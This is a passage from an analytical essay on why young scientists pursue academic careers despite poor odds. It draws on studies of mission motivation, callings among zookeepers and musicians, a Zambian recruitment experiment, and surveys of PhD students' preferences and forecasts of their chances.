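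They also estimated what the academics could have earned in industry. The figure was higher for those who spent more time on development and lower for those who spent more time on research. A professor who mostly does research may therefore be giving up less pay than the average gap suggests.

### From a job offer to a small chance of a job

None of these researchers measured people's taste for science before they decided whether to start a PhD. Roach and Sauermann surveyed people already in graduate school, who may have learned from their professors to value independence. Students who had decided on industry may also have convinced themselves that they never cared much about publishing, and answered the survey accordingly. Sauermann and Stephan note that researchers in companies may likewise come to care less about freedom after years of having less of it.

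*Science PhD Career Preferences* (Sauermann and Roach, 2012) reports that academic careers lose appeal over the course of the PhD, even though advisers encourage them. Graduate school therefore doesn't simply teach everyone to want to be a professor. But students can lose interest in an academic career and still value independence, so the finding doesn't show that their taste for independence existed before graduate school.

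Candidates' survey answers about pay are also hypothetical. Stern studied real job offers, but the biologists who held them had already completed a PhD and most of a postdoc. A first-year student, by contrast, has to give up money now for a job she probably won't get.

Trying for a professorship makes sense for an aspiring scientist only if its freedom is worth more to her than the pay she would lose, and by enough to make up for the likely failure. Suppose a professorship pays $25,000 a year less than an industrial job and she values its freedom at exactly $25,000 a year. She would be willing to accept the pay cut, but the two jobs are equally good for her, so she has no reason to spend even a month trying to get the professorship.

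By a rough calculation, the freedom and other attractions of a faculty post must be worth at least $25,000 + $2,000/p a year, where p is the chance of getting one. This uses the earlier estimate that a three-year postdoc costs about $60,000, and assumes that a faculty career lasts 30 years, that a failed applicant gets the same industrial job as before, and that a dollar later is worth as much as a dollar now.

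| Chance of a faculty post | Yearly value needed to justify the postdoc |
|---|---|
| 5% | $65,000 |
| 15% | about $38,000 |
| 24% | about $33,000 |

For someone who could earn $100,000 in industry, Stern's discount is about $17,000, well below every figure in the table. If only half of the $25,000 pay gap is a real loss, as the Belgian results might suggest, each figure drops by $12,500, and the figure for a 15% chance becomes about $26,000. The attractions of a professorship might be worth that much to many scientists, since they also include security and prestige that Stern's comparison doesn't capture. With a 5% chance, the attractions would still have to be worth more than $50,000 a year.

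An average taste for independence therefore probably can't explain why people take postdocs at the true odds, but a strong one can. The candidates who refused to give up publishing for almost any amount of money might be right to try even at 5% odds. The surveys measured how much pay people would give up to publish while working at a company, not to have a professor's freedom, so they don't show whether there are enough such people to fill the available postdocs.

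The calculation changes considerably if the scientist enjoys the postdoc itself. Suppose she values postdoctoral research at $17,000 a year more than industrial work. Over three years that comes to $51,000, which reduces the cost of the postdoc from $60,000 to $9,000. If she has a 5% chance of a professorship and faces the full pay gap, the professorship needs to be worth only $31,000 a year to her instead of $65,000. This reasoning works for someone who loves working at the bench and following a problem, because a postdoc can do that from the first day. It works much less well for someone who wants to choose the problems, since she may have to wait for a faculty post.

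## 2005 to 2020: How a sense of mission affects career choice

Mission motivation leads some scientists to accept poor terms because they think their work will help other people. A malaria researcher might turn down a better-paid job at a cosmetics firm even if the laboratories are equally pleasant and her relatives find the jobs equally impressive.

A sense of mission often comes mixed with enjoyment and a desire for prestige, but bad news can affect each motive differently. If a malaria researcher learns after ten years that her vaccine doesn't work, she has still had ten years of interesting work, and perhaps a professorship and a prize, but she hasn't helped anyone. If the vaccine works but a rival gets the credit, she loses the prestige but still achieves her mission.

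Someone who cares only about malaria could also take the cosmetics job and donate the extra salary. The economists Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak say many people wouldn't find that as good, because donors can't be sure what an organisation will do with their money and because people want to take part in the work themselves, a motive known as "warm glow".

### What an employer saves by sharing the mission

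*Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) models workers who care about a project's success as well as their pay. Its examples include doctors committed to saving lives and researchers committed to advancing knowledge. Caring about a project's success is broader than mission motivation, since new knowledge need not help anyone.

In the model, an employer hires one worker for a project that either succeeds or fails. The worker's effort, e, is the chance of success, and it costs him e²/2. The employer can't observe effort, so she pays a low fixed wage plus a bonus, b, if the project succeeds. Success is worth π to her. To the worker it is worth the bonus plus θ, the value he puts on the mission, so he chooses

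e = b + θ

A larger bonus makes success more likely but leaves the employer with less of the gain. She therefore picks the b that maximises (π − b)(b + θ), which is

b = (π − θ)/2

or zero if the worker values success more than she does. In the following example, success is worth $60,000 to the employer, and one unit in the formulas is $100,000.

| | Worker who cares only about money | Worker who shares the mission |
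|---|---|---|
| Value of success apart from pay | $0 | $20,000 |
| Bonus for success | $30,000 | $20,000 |
| Chance of success | 30% | 40% |
| Employer's expected gain, before the fixed wage | $9,000 | $16,000 |
| Worker's expected gain, after the cost of effort and before the fixed wage | $4,500 | $8,000 |

The worker who shares the mission gets a smaller bonus, works harder, and is still better off. If both workers have outside offers good enough that the employer has to match them, the gap between their bonuses widens from $10,000 to the full $20,000. Stern measured the same kind of discount among biologists, who accepted lower pay in exchange for the freedom to publish rather than for a mission.

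Besley and Ghatak then let employers with different missions compete for workers. In the only stable outcome, each worker joins an employer who shares his mission, because a matched pair produces more and can always outbid a mismatched one. The model therefore predicts that people apply to organisations whose purpose they share, and that those who care only about money go to ordinary firms. It also predicts that mission-driven organisations resist change, since a new mission would demotivate the people who came for the old one.

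As evidence for their model, Besley and Ghatak cite the fact that American for-profit hospitals rely more on performance bonuses for their managers than non-profit ones do. But this could also be because non-profit hospitals have goals that are harder to measure and reward.

The model explains low pay much better than poor odds. Besley and Ghatak assume exactly as many motivated workers as jobs with a matching mission, so nobody trains for years and then fails to find a post. They also assume that all workers are equally able, that employers can see who is motivated, and that motivation never changes. *Markets Incentives and the Evolution of Intrinsic Motivation* (Besley and Ghatak, 2016) drops the last assumption and models how workers acquire motivation through socialisation. Doctoral students may acquire a sense of mission in this way, from their supervisors, after they have enrolled.

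### Zookeepers and the price of duty

Zookeepers earn little for their level of education, have few chances of promotion, and do work that is dirty and sometimes dangerous. In *The call of the wild*, Bunderson and Thompson (2009) interviewed American zookeepers about what the job meant to them, and many described it as a calling. They formed hypotheses from the interviews and tested them in a survey of keepers from 157 zoos in the United States and Canada.

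The survey supported the hypotheses, according to the abstract that Peter (2011) reprinted on the Zoo News Digest blog. Keepers with a sense of calling identified more strongly with their occupation and found more meaning in it. They were also more likely to see the work as a moral duty, to sacrifice pay, personal time and comfort for it, and to hold their zoo to a higher standard. BYU News, the news service of Thompson's university, reports that these keepers were also more satisfied with their work.

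Bunderson and Thompson compare this attitude with the Protestant reformers' idea of a calling. A sense of duty can affect the entry rule by lowering the value of the alternative (A) instead of raising the enjoyment of the work (T). For example, a keeper might be able to earn $10,000 more elsewhere but feel so guilty about leaving her animals that she would pay $15,000 to avoid it. Her zoo could then refuse her a $10,000 raise without losing her. The motivated worker in Besley and Ghatak's model, by contrast, accepts a smaller bonus because success makes him happy.

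This is how a calling exposes people to exploitation, but the survey doesn't measure how much exploitation there is. Keepers' willingness to sacrifice pay for a calling does not prove that zoos pay them less. Testing that would require comparing the pay of keepers with and without a calling who do the same job equally well. Keepers with a calling may also be the ones who object when a manager wants to save money in ways that harm the animals.

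The survey also covered only people who already worked as zookeepers. Someone who has given up money and weekends for years may come to describe the work as a duty because that makes sense of the sacrifice. *Follow Your Heart or Your Head?* (Dobrow Riza and Heller, 2014) raises this problem with most research on callings and avoids it by using measurements taken before people had chosen a career.

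### Young musicians and their opinion of their talent

Dobrow Riza and Heller followed 450 amateur musicians from two elite American summer programmes for 11 years, surveying them five times between the ages of about 17 and 28. Music is a good comparison for academic science because the odds are also poor. Dobrow Riza and Heller cite press reports that even at the most elite American conservatories, only 10% to 15% of students have full-time work in music by graduation. Over 30% of Juilliard's class of 1994 had left professional music ten years later.

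They define a calling as a "consuming, meaningful passion" for a domain, and they measured how strong it was rather than whether people had one. In earlier work by Dobrow and Tosti-Kharas, people's scores were very stable over six weeks (correlations of 0.83 to 0.86) but much less so over seven years (0.38). Over the longer period, the earlier score accounted for only about 14% of the variation in the later one, so many teenagers with a strong calling had a weaker one as adults.

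Dobrow Riza and Heller measured ability by asking the musicians to rate themselves and by counting their awards from music competitions, which experts judge. They also recorded how much of each person's degree was in music and how much the person later worked in music professionally.

Teenagers with a stronger calling to music rated their own ability more highly as young adults, regardless of their actual ability. Those who rated themselves more highly were more likely to pursue music as a career, but competition awards did not predict who pursued it. An earlier paper, *The development of calling* (Dobrow, 2007), followed 567 young musicians for three and a half years. Involvement in music and encouragement from other people predicted how strong a musician's calling was, but ability did not significantly predict it.

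So a strong calling is poor evidence of talent, and it can make people overrate themselves. In the entry rule, the same passion can raise both T and p. Suppose two violinists each have a 5% chance of an orchestra job. One enters because she loves practising, and the other because her calling persuades her that her chance is 10%. Only the second is making a mistake, but both would say they have a passion for music.

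Self-rated ability differs from a belief about one's own chances, however, because a violinist can think she is superb and still know that orchestras have few vacancies. The result about awards also needs some caution, because awards go only to people who enter competitions and the summer programmes had probably already turned away weaker players. When everyone in a sample is good, the remaining differences in ability may be too small to predict careers. Talent would presumably matter more in a sample that included ordinary school musicians.

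Dobrow Riza and Heller also cite a 2012 study in which Dobrow and Tosti-Kharas found that people with stronger callings were more likely to ignore discouraging career advice, even when it might be useful. Frank advice may therefore do little to correct overconfidence, since the people most likely to overrate themselves would be the least likely to listen. But whether ignoring advice is a mistake depends on what the advice is about. A violinist who hears that orchestras pay badly may have already known this and decided that she doesn't mind. If her teacher tells her that she isn't good enough, however, her passion for music doesn't justify continuing to believe that her chance is 10%.

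### The Zambian recruitment experiment

The musicians' results might suggest that emotional appeals attract the wrong people. Governments and charities often worry about the opposite, that offering careers and money will attract people who don't care. *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) tested this worry with real recruitment in Zambia.

In 2010 the Zambian government created a new civil-service job for community health workers, who would mainly visit rural households and refer people to clinics. It wanted two workers in each of 167 communities. Ashraf and colleagues randomly divided the 48 districts into two equal groups. In one group, recruitment posters used the phrase "boost your career" and listed higher posts such as nurse and clinical officer. In the other, posters used the question "Want to serve your community?" and presented the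 job as a way to gain skills that would help family and neighbours. Neither poster mentioned pay.

The job was the same everywhere. All recruits trained together for a year and received the same information about promotion, so later differences in performance should come from who applied rather than what they had been promised. Ashraf and colleagues checked this by asking recruits to divide 50 beans among cards listing benefits of the job. On arrival, recruits attracted by the career poster put 16% of their beans on career prospects, compared with 12% in the other group. After the training, the two groups gave almost the same answers. Serving the community got the most beans in both groups and both years.

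The researchers interviewed 1,585 applicants and measured social motivation by combining two answers. Each applicant said whether she expected to stay in the community, and chose a picture of two circles to show how much she thought her interests overlapped with the community's.

| | Career poster | Service poster |
|---|---|---|
| **All interviewed applicants** | | |
| Exam score | 24.8 | 23.3 |
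| Aiming for a higher-ranked health job | 25% | 19% |
| Social motivation | 2.34 | 2.51 |
| **Those the selection panels chose** | | |
| Exam score | 27.2 | 25.6 |
| Aiming for a higher-ranked health job | 36% | 25% |
| Social motivation | 2.55 | 2.55 |

The career poster attracted applicants who had better exam results and were more ambitious. They were also less prosocial on average, but this difference was not statistically significant, so the abstract's claim that career prospects attract less prosocial applicants is stronger than the evidence. The difference didn't matter for hiring, because the local panels gave most weight to exam results, and the applicants with the best results were about equally prosocial under either poster.

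Ashraf and colleagues explain this by differences in what people could earn elsewhere. Suppose the job pays 60, and helping the community is worth up to 50 more to those who care most. Someone of modest ability who could earn 70 elsewhere applies if helping is worth more than 10 to her. A very able person who could earn 115 elsewhere won't apply, however much she cares. If the job also offers career prospects worth 20 to everyone, the person of modest ability will apply even if she doesn't care at all, but the very able one will apply only if helping is worth more than 35 to her. The new applicants therefore include less able people who care little about helping and very able people who care a lot, and the panels hire the most able.

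Over 18 months, the workers recruited with the career poster each made 94 more household visits than the other workers, an increase of 29%. They reported similar working hours and stayed in the job at the same rate. In their areas, 30% more women gave birth at health centres, and the share of young children who were underweight was about 5 percentage points lower than the 21% in the other areas. The result for underweight children is less certain than the result for visits, because its p-value was between 0.06 and 0.11, depending on the method. However, a combined measure of all the health practices and outcomes was clearly better in the career-poster areas.

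Ashraf told the American Economic Association that a small difference in talent can make a huge difference in outcomes. But measured talent may be only part of the explanation. Exam scores and other recorded traits explained 44% of the gap in visits, and the rest came from traits of these recruits that the researchers had not measured.

Other recruitment experiments agree only in part. According to Ashraf and colleagues, Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013) found that higher salaries for civil-service jobs attracted better-qualified candidates who were just as prosocial. Deserranno (2019), by contrast, found that higher expected earnings from a charity's job made prosocial candidates less likely to apply. That job combined health work with selling goods, so applicants may have taken high earnings as a sign that it was mostly about selling.

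### Scientists who want to solve a problem

A mathematician can be devoted to a conjecture without thinking that its proof will help anyone. Her passion is a calling by the definition used in the research on musicians, which doesn't mention other people, but it isn't mission motivation. A cancer researcher may have both. The evidence that a calling makes people overrate themselves therefore applies most directly to scientists who love a subject. It may also apply to those who mainly want to do good, but none of these studies tested that separately.

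The Zambian results transfer less easily. Ashraf and colleagues name three conditions for expecting similar results elsewhere: everyone knows that the job does good, the people hiring can recognise ability, and ability earns more outside the job than in it. Much medical research probably meets the first condition, but a lot of basic research doesn't. Hiring committees can judge ability from publication lists and references, though how well these measure it is debatable. The third condition plausibly holds for a chemist with good offers from industry. If all three hold, poor career prospects would keep out some very able people who care a great deal about the work, because they have the most to give up.

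Applicants in Zambia also risked much less than aspiring scientists do. There were about seven applicants for each post, so an average applicant had a chance of around 14%, close to the earlier estimate of 15% for a chemistry postdoc who wants a research-intensive faculty job. But applying in Zambia took a form and a day at an interview, while the postdoc risks several years of low pay. Most eligible people in these districts also had little to lose by switching, since about half of them had no paid work.

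The advertised career also had fairly poor odds. By 2019, only 5 of the 307 workers who had started in 2012 had applied for training for a higher post, and 3 had got a place. The researchers don't say how many of the others had wanted to apply but been discouraged. Mission motivation here means willingness to accept lower pay, and the experiment can't show whether community-minded people would have done so because both groups had the same pay.

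Someone who wants to do good has one more reason than the mathematician to stay out of a crowded field. If she gets a faculty post, another applicant doesn't. Suppose her research would do 100 units of good and the runner-up's would do 95. Hiring her then adds only 5 units, so her mission should add much less to the value of the prize (F) than she might think. The mathematician wants to prove the conjecture herself, so the post is worth no less to her if the runner-up would probably have proved it too.

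## 2010 to 2017: What doctoral students wanted and knew

People can value a faculty post more because they enjoy research or feel a sense of mission, yet not know how likely they are to get one. Starting in 2010, Sauermann and Roach asked American doctoral students what they wanted and what they expected. They took names from department websites at 39 research universities, which trained about 40% of the country's new science and engineering PhDs, and invited nearly 30,000 students and postdocs. About 30% replied. They surveyed the students again in 2013, when many had graduated and some had become postdocs.

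### The postdoc as the default

The 2016 analysis covers 5,928 people who were doctoral students in 2010. About 79% of those in the life sciences planned to do a postdoc, as did 53% of those in chemistry, physics, engineering and computer science. When Sauermann and Roach told students to ignore job availability and rate several careers, more than a third of those planning a postdoc rated some other career above a research professorship.

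Many of these students thought they needed a postdoc anyway. In the life sciences, 78% of respondents believed that a research job in industry required at least a year of postdoctoral training, as did 42% in the other fields. Sauermann and Roach found little evidence on whether a postdoc helps people outside academia. Kahn and Ginther's earnings figures suggest that a postdoc often doesn't help them in biomedicine.

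This belief can lead a student to choose wrongly even if she knows the exact odds of getting a faculty post. A biologist who wrongly thinks that companies won't hire her without a postdoc underrates her best alternative (A in the entry rule), so she thinks she gives up nothing by doing one.

Only 62% of students in the life sciences and 56% in other fields said they had thought about their careers to a large or great extent, and those who had thought more were less likely to plan a postdoc. Sauermann and Roach suggest that many students treat the postdoc as the default until they examine their options. In Georgia Tech's *Significant Portion of Postdoc Researchers Eye Non-Academic Careers, Study Shows*, Roach calls it an "easy natural next step" that keeps the academic option open. Causation could also run the other way, because a student who has decided to leave academia has to find out about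 companies and write a different kind of CV, which would make her think harder about her career.

By 2013, 74% of the life-science graduates and 46% of the others had taken a postdoc. Sauermann and Roach asked 1,006 postdocs for their reasons, and the most common was to improve their chance of getting the job they wanted. Among those who in 2010 hadn't planned to do a postdoc, the most common reason was difficulty finding another job, which made the postdoc a "holding pattern".

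Students who thought jobs were scarce were no more or less likely to plan a postdoc, but those who thought their preferred job required more postdoc years were much more likely to plan one. Sauermann and Roach conclude that a bad job market encourages people to do postdocs because they need more training to compete. They may be right, but these two results don't establish it. Suppose two students hear that faculty jobs are scarce, and one gives up on a postdoc while the other decides she needs two. Their reactions would cancel out in the average. A student may also believe that her field requires three years because everyone in her laboratory has done three, and have no view about scarcity.

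Another factor is that postdoc positions are easy to get. Gould (2015) points out in *How to build a better PhD* that laboratory heads rely on cheap students and postdocs to get the most science out of their grants, so they have little reason to turn people away.

### A nearly correct guess about the market

Sauermann and Roach asked respondents what share of PhDs in their field held a tenure-track position five years after graduation. Respondents in the life sciences put the share at 14.75%, close to the official figure of 14.3% published in 2012. This suggests that ignorance of how scarce faculty posts are does not explain why people in the life sciences do postdocs.

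The figure published in 2016 was 10.6% for both 2010 and 2013, the years of the two surveys. Respondents almost matched the figure in print, 14.3%, but were about four percentage points too high for the market they faced. The 14.3% describes 2008, so someone who relied on it would have been 3.7 points too high. The error is real but modest, because people who believe that six in seven of their peers won't have a tenure-track job still know that the odds are poor.

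The accurate answers are probably better evidence about postdocs than about new students. Sauermann and Roach present them with their results on postdocs, and the people they describe as knowing the market are postdocs. New PhD students were more hopeful when the researchers asked a looser question. In *The declining interest in an academic career* (Roach and Sauermann, 2017), first- and second-year students put the chance that a PhD in their field "can find" a research faculty post at 49%. Three years later, the same students put it at about a third.

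The 49% and the 14.75% measure different things. "Can find" sets no deadline, and a student may take it to mean the chance for someone who tries. But the same people answered the same question twice, so the fall shows that their view of the market had changed a good deal. The evidence against the misinformation account is therefore much stronger for the decision to do a postdoc than for the decision to start a PhD.

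A group's average estimate can be accurate even when many of its members are badly informed. If half of the respondents had said 5% and the other half 24.5%, the average would also have been 14.75%. The more optimistic half might then have been the ones who applied for faculty posts.

### Confidence among people who want the job

Because many graduates never compete for faculty posts, those who do have better odds than the average for their field. Survey figures for the life sciences show roughly how much better. Of every 100 graduates, 74 took a postdoc, and 60% of postdocs said they did it mainly to get a tenure-track post, which makes about 44 aspiring professors. If they won all of the 10.6 tenure-track posts that go to every 100 graduates, their chance would be about 24%, more than twice the rate for the field. The true figure is lower, since some posts go to people who skipped the postdoc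 or started it for another reason. Still, a life-science postdoc who gives herself a 20% chance may be right.

Sauermann and Roach asked postdocs who wanted faculty posts to estimate their chance of a tenure-track position five years after graduation. They found evidence of overconfidence in the life sciences but not in chemistry or physics. However, chemistry doctoral students surveyed in 2017 were far too optimistic.

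The five-year deadline could explain part of the difference between fields, because some life scientists do long postdocs and get faculty jobs only after it has passed. Those who expected a job within five years count as overconfident on Sauermann and Roach's question, even though they were right that they would get one.

Chelsea Lowther, one of the students Woolston (2015) interviewed for *Nature* in *Uncertain futures*, knew the job market was poor but still expected to succeed. Lowther, who was studying clinical genetics in Toronto, said "I'm aware of how bleak the prospects are" but expected things to "fall into place". She may not have been overconfident, because she had just won a three-year national grant worth C$105,000 and her chances were probably better than those of most students in her field. The interview doesn't show whether they were as good as she thought.

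### What postdocs didn't know about other jobs

Only 4% of life-science postdocs told Sauermann and Roach that they felt a "severe lack of information" about careers in academic research. The share was much higher for every alternative:

| Career | Felt a severe lack of information |
|---|---|
| Academic research | 4% |
| Government research | 21% |
| Research in established firms | 34% |
| Research in startups | 42% |
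| Non-research careers | 44% |

The figures in other fields were not much lower. Sauermann and Roach conclude that more warnings about faculty jobs may do little, and that young scientists mainly need to learn about other careers. Researchers have since run experiments on whether placement figures change students' plans.

It isn't obvious that ignorance of industry pushes people into postdocs, however. In the earlier example, an industrial job is worth 100 today, or 90 after a failed attempt at a faculty career, and the attempt as a whole is worth 95.5. Suppose a student underrates industrial jobs by 10 points, whether she takes one now or later. She then values the job today at 90 and the attempt at 86. Taking the job today still looks better, by 4 points instead of 4.5, because with a 5% chance of a faculty career she will almost certainly end up in industry either way.

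A student's mistake about working in industry matters more if it concerns only her prospects before a postdoc or only those after it. If she thinks companies will hire her after a postdoc but not before, she may see no good alternative to doing one. She could also wrongly assume that a postdoc will raise her salary in industry.

The survey measured how informed people felt, which may differ from how informed they were. For example, a student who wrongly believes that half of all PhDs can become research professors doesn't feel uninformed.

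Knowing about more careers doesn't necessarily help people choose one. In *Career Development among American Biomedical Postdocs*, Gibbs, McGready and Griffin (2015) surveyed 1,002 postdocs between October 2012 and January 2013. On average, the postdocs knew more about their options than they had at the start of the PhD but were less clear about their goals. Most said their postdoctoral institution offered structured help with career development, but fewer than a third had received such help from their graduate department, when it could still have affected whether they did a postdoc.

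These postdocs were not a random sample, and they had to recall how they had felt years before. Gibbs and colleagues also left out people on temporary visas, who make up most postdocs in the United States, because visa rules affect their choices in different ways.

### What advisers encouraged

Students may also pursue academic careers because their professors want them to. In their 2012 analysis of 4,109 students in the life sciences, chemistry and physics, Sauermann and Roach asked how strongly laboratories and departments encouraged or discouraged various careers. Students reported strong encouragement for research professorships far more often than for any other career. The gap was especially large in the life sciences, where the smallest share of graduates reach the tenure track. It also appeared in chemistry, even though more than half of the chemists counted research in an established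 firm among their favourite careers.

Few students reported that their professors actively discouraged other careers, and many reported neither encouragement nor discouragement. Sauermann and Roach suggest that advisers may discuss industry but deliberately stay neutral, or that the subject may never come up. A student whose adviser never mentions industry could easily conclude that the adviser disapproves of it.

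Advisers may do this without bad motives, because they chose academia themselves and may know little about other jobs. Gould adds that because the system worked for them, they are tempted to tell students that one more experiment, publication or year will be enough. Such advice raises a student's estimate of her chances (p in the entry rule). An adviser who talks about the pleasure of running a laboratory instead raises the value of the prize (F), which doesn't necessarily mislead anyone.

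But advisers don't fully control what students want. Woolston reported that just over a third of respondents to *Nature*'s 2015 survey said their advisers had helped shape their career plans, while more than half named their own online research. Half said their supervisor was open to their leaving academia. In the survey by Gibbs and colleagues, half of the postdocs thought their graduate advisers had equally supported academic and non-academic careers, but only 31% said so of their departments.

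Interest in academia also fell during the PhD despite the encouragement. Sauermann and Roach compared students early in the PhD with those about to look for jobs. In the life sciences, 57% of early students and 50% of late ones gave a research professorship their highest rating. The shares were 60% and 53% in physics, and 45% and 32% in chemistry.

The early and late students were different people, so the late ones might have been less keen from the start. To check this, Sauermann and Roach asked the late students to recall their original plans. In the life sciences, 18.3% had stopped putting the research professorship first and 8.7% had started to, a net loss of 9.6 points. Government research gained 10.9 points. People tend to remember their old aims as closer to their present ones than they were, so the real changes may have been larger.

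### Who lost interest

Roach and Sauermann surveyed 854 students in 2010, in their first or second year, and again in 2013, in their fourth or fifth, so they did not have to rely on students' memories. Both times they asked how attractive each career was, "putting job availability aside". They counted a student as interested in academia if she called a research professorship attractive or extremely attractive.

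About 80% of the students were interested at the start. Three years later, 55% of all the students were still interested and 25% had lost interest, nearly a third of those who began with it. Another 5% had become interested, and 15% were not interested at either time. Among those who lost interest, the average rating fell well below the cutoff, from 4.3 to 2.2 on a five-point scale, while the average for those who stayed interested hardly changed.

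| Field | Interested at the start | Lost interest | Loss as a share of those interested at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life sciences | 83% | 25% | 30% |
| Chemistry | 60% | 30% | 50% |
| Physics | 92% | 26% | 28% |
| Engineering | 76% | 24% | 32% |
| Computer science | 80% | 15% | 19% |

Chemists were the least interested in faculty jobs at the start and lost interest most often, though there were only 107 of them. A chemistry department that counts the first-year students who want these jobs will therefore greatly overestimate how many of its students will want them by the end of the PhD.

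Two measurements three years apart also miss people who change their minds in between. *The National Longitudinal Study of Young Life Scientists*, a smaller study of biomedical students, found that 42 intended to pursue academic research at the start of the PhD and 39 at graduation. But only 11 of the 39 had held that intention throughout, and 19 had started with little or none. So at most 20 of the original 42 still intended to pursue academic research when they graduated.

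### What predicted the loss

Roach and Sauermann compared how the two groups changed between 2010 and 2013. Each cell gives the 2010 figure, then the 2013 figure.

| | Stayed interested | Lost interest |
|---|---|---|
| Interested in basic research | 92%, 92% | 87%, 53% |
| Think freedom to choose projects is important | 92%, 88% | 86%, 61% |
| Interested in commercialisation | 42%, 38% | 44%, 55% |
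| Think income is important | 79%, 80% | 78%, 80% |
| Rating of own research ability (0 to 10) | 6.39, 6.98 | 6.00, 5.99 |
| Publications | 0.96, 2.72 | 0.80, 2.29 |
| Chance that a PhD in the field can find a research faculty post | 49%, 34% | 49%, 29% |
| Think research funding is readily available | 38%, 15% | 36%, 15% |

The two groups became more pessimistic about jobs and funding by similar amounts, and both raised their estimates of how long a postdoc lasts by roughly a third of a year. They differed in their taste for science. Those who lost interest in academia had also become much less interested in basic research and cared less about choosing their own projects.

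The same pattern appeared when Roach and Sauermann considered all the changes together and controlled for field, university and personal background. A one-step drop in a student's interest in basic research, on a five-step scale, roughly doubled the risk of losing interest in academia relative to staying interested. A one-step drop in the importance the student placed on freedom raised that relative risk by about half. Changes in beliefs about faculty jobs had no statistically significant effect. The estimate may have been too imprecise to detect one, but the range of plausible effects was fairly small. If a student's estimate of the chance of getting a faculty post fell by 20 percentage points, the relative risk would rise by about 14% on the central estimate, and by about a third at the upper end of the 95% confidence interval.

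Roach and Sauermann told students to put job availability aside, so a student who followed the instruction would give the same rating whether she thought her chance was 50% or 5%. A student who thought professors had the best job in the world but gave up because she couldn't get it would count as still interested. The result is good evidence that many students stop wanting the job for reasons other than its scarcity, but it can't show that scarcity doesn't stop people from trying.

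It is also unclear which change came first. A student may stop enjoying basic research and then turn away from academia, or decide to join a company and then realize she never cared much for basic research. Students who had started to think more about their careers were more likely to lose interest in academia, which fits either order. Foreign students lost interest less often than US citizens (16% versus 27%). Visa rules that make it harder for them to join American companies might be part of the reason, but Roach and Sauermann didn't test this.

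Students who stayed interested had also come to rate their own ability more highly, while those who lost interest had not. Publications, a more objective measure of ability, did not predict who lost interest and were only weakly related to self-rated ability (a correlation of about 0.2). Dobrow Riza and Heller found a similar pattern in young musicians.

This kind of sorting could produce an overconfident group of postdocs even if new students judged their ability correctly on average. Suppose that five of ten equally able students overestimate their ability and the other five underestimate it. If the five who underestimate themselves lose interest in academia, everyone who remains is overconfident, although nobody's opinion of herself has risen.

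Students tended to rate themselves above average. Roach and Sauermann asked them to rate their research ability relative to peers in their specialty, with 5 as average. The mean was 6.17 early in the PhD and 6.64 three years later. These ratings may be partly accurate, since the students were at leading universities and may have compared themselves with people elsewhere.

### Hope and forecast in *Nature*'s surveys

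In a 2015 *Nature* survey of more than 3,400 graduate students around the world, 78% said they were "likely" or "very likely" to pursue a research career in academia. Gould took this as a sign that many were overly optimistic, because only about 26% of American PhD students go on to a tenured or tenure-track post.

But a person can pursue a career without expecting to get it. A student who plans to apply for academic jobs for two years and then join a company is very likely to pursue an academic career, even if she puts her chance of success at 5%. The other answers suggest that many respondents understood the question this way. Woolston reports that more than 60% also said they were likely or very likely to pursue a job in industry, and 61% said the same of research for a government or foundation. The three figures add up to about 200%, so the average respondent called about two of the three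 careers likely, and the answers can't all have been forecasts of where people would end up.

The comparison also matches a global group with an American rate. In North America, only 32% of respondents called themselves "very likely" to pursue an academic career, which is close to the American rate of 26%. This doesn't show that they were well calibrated, since a better comparison would need each student's own probability estimate and eventual outcome.

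British figures have the same problem. Times Higher Education's *PhD students 'lack support for careers outside academia'* reports that 46% of UK respondents in *Nature*'s 2025 survey named academia as their first-choice sector. In 2019, according to an earlier Times Higher Education article, 67% of UK respondents said they were likely or very likely to pursue academic research. The 2025 figure measures first choices and the 2019 figure measures intentions to try, so the 21-point difference should not be read as a fall. Interest does seem to have declined somewhat, though, since *More than academia*, a report from the British higher education think tank HEPI, finds that fewer students rank academia first than in 2019.

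*Nature*'s latest survey, in May and June 2025, had 3,785 respondents in 107 countries. It asked which sector students would most like to work in "ultimately", which is a clearer measure of hope. *Charting the STEM PhD student landscape* (Powell, 2025) reports that 52% chose academia, up from 48% in 2022, while industry fell from 28% to 24%. Since starting their PhD, 37% had become more likely to pursue an academic research career and 34% less likely. *Nature*'s *How money, politics and technology are redefining the PhD experience in 2025* (2025) notes that respondents chose whether to take part. The journal advertised the survey on its website and by email, and its readers may be keener on research than other students are, so a change of four points could come from who happened to answer.

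Among those who didn't rank academia first, half blamed the discouraging funding climate and 45% blamed competition or a shortage of jobs. Roach and Sauermann found no link between job expectations and the loss of interest, but they had told students to put job availability aside, and *Nature* hadn't. *Nature* also asked for reasons only from students who preferred another sector. Those who still wanted to be professors might have complained about funding just as much. Roach and Sauermann found that students who lost interest and students who kept it had become equally pessimistic about funding.

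A sudden shock may also affect students differently from a scarcity that has lasted for decades. In early 2025 the US government terminated or froze nearly $3 billion in research grants. In *Before the Exodus*, Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026) surveyed 916 young American biomedical scientists shortly after the changes began. Barely half said they were likely to stay in academia, down 22 percentage points from the share who recalled feeling that way six months earlier. Because respondents gave both answers after the cuts, misremembering may explain part of the drop. A postdoc who has lost her grant may also say she is unlikely to stay but still want a faculty post as much as ever.

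## 2017 to 2024: Students' forecasts compared with outcomes

In autumn 2017, Ganguli, Gaulé and Vuletić Čugalj asked American chemistry students for the probabilities that *Nature*'s surveys lack. *Chasing the academic dream* (2022) is the published version of that study, which supplied the believed chance of 24% in the entry-rule example.

### What the chemists expected

Ganguli and colleagues emailed 9,141 graduate students listed on the websites of the highest-ranked US chemistry departments (54 in the 2021 version of the paper, 56 in the published one). About 15% (1,330) responded. Students used sliders from 0 to 100 to estimate their own and their peers' chances of eventually having a tenure-track position at a research-intensive US university. Some respondents later received real placement figures as part of an experiment.

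On average, students put their own chance of becoming a professor at a research-intensive university at 24%, and their peers' chance at 24.5%. Historically, about 5% of chemistry PhDs have reached such a post. If the students' forecasts of their own chances were right, 320 of the respondents would become professors at these universities, compared with 66 at the historical rate.

The averages slightly overstate the typical student's error because some students guessed much too high. Just under 30% of respondents put the share of successful peers at 10% or less, which Ganguli and colleagues count as correct. Another 25% answered between 11% and 20%, and the remaining 45% answered higher. The median answer was therefore between 11% and 20%, still two to four times the real rate.

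### Whether 5% is a fair benchmark

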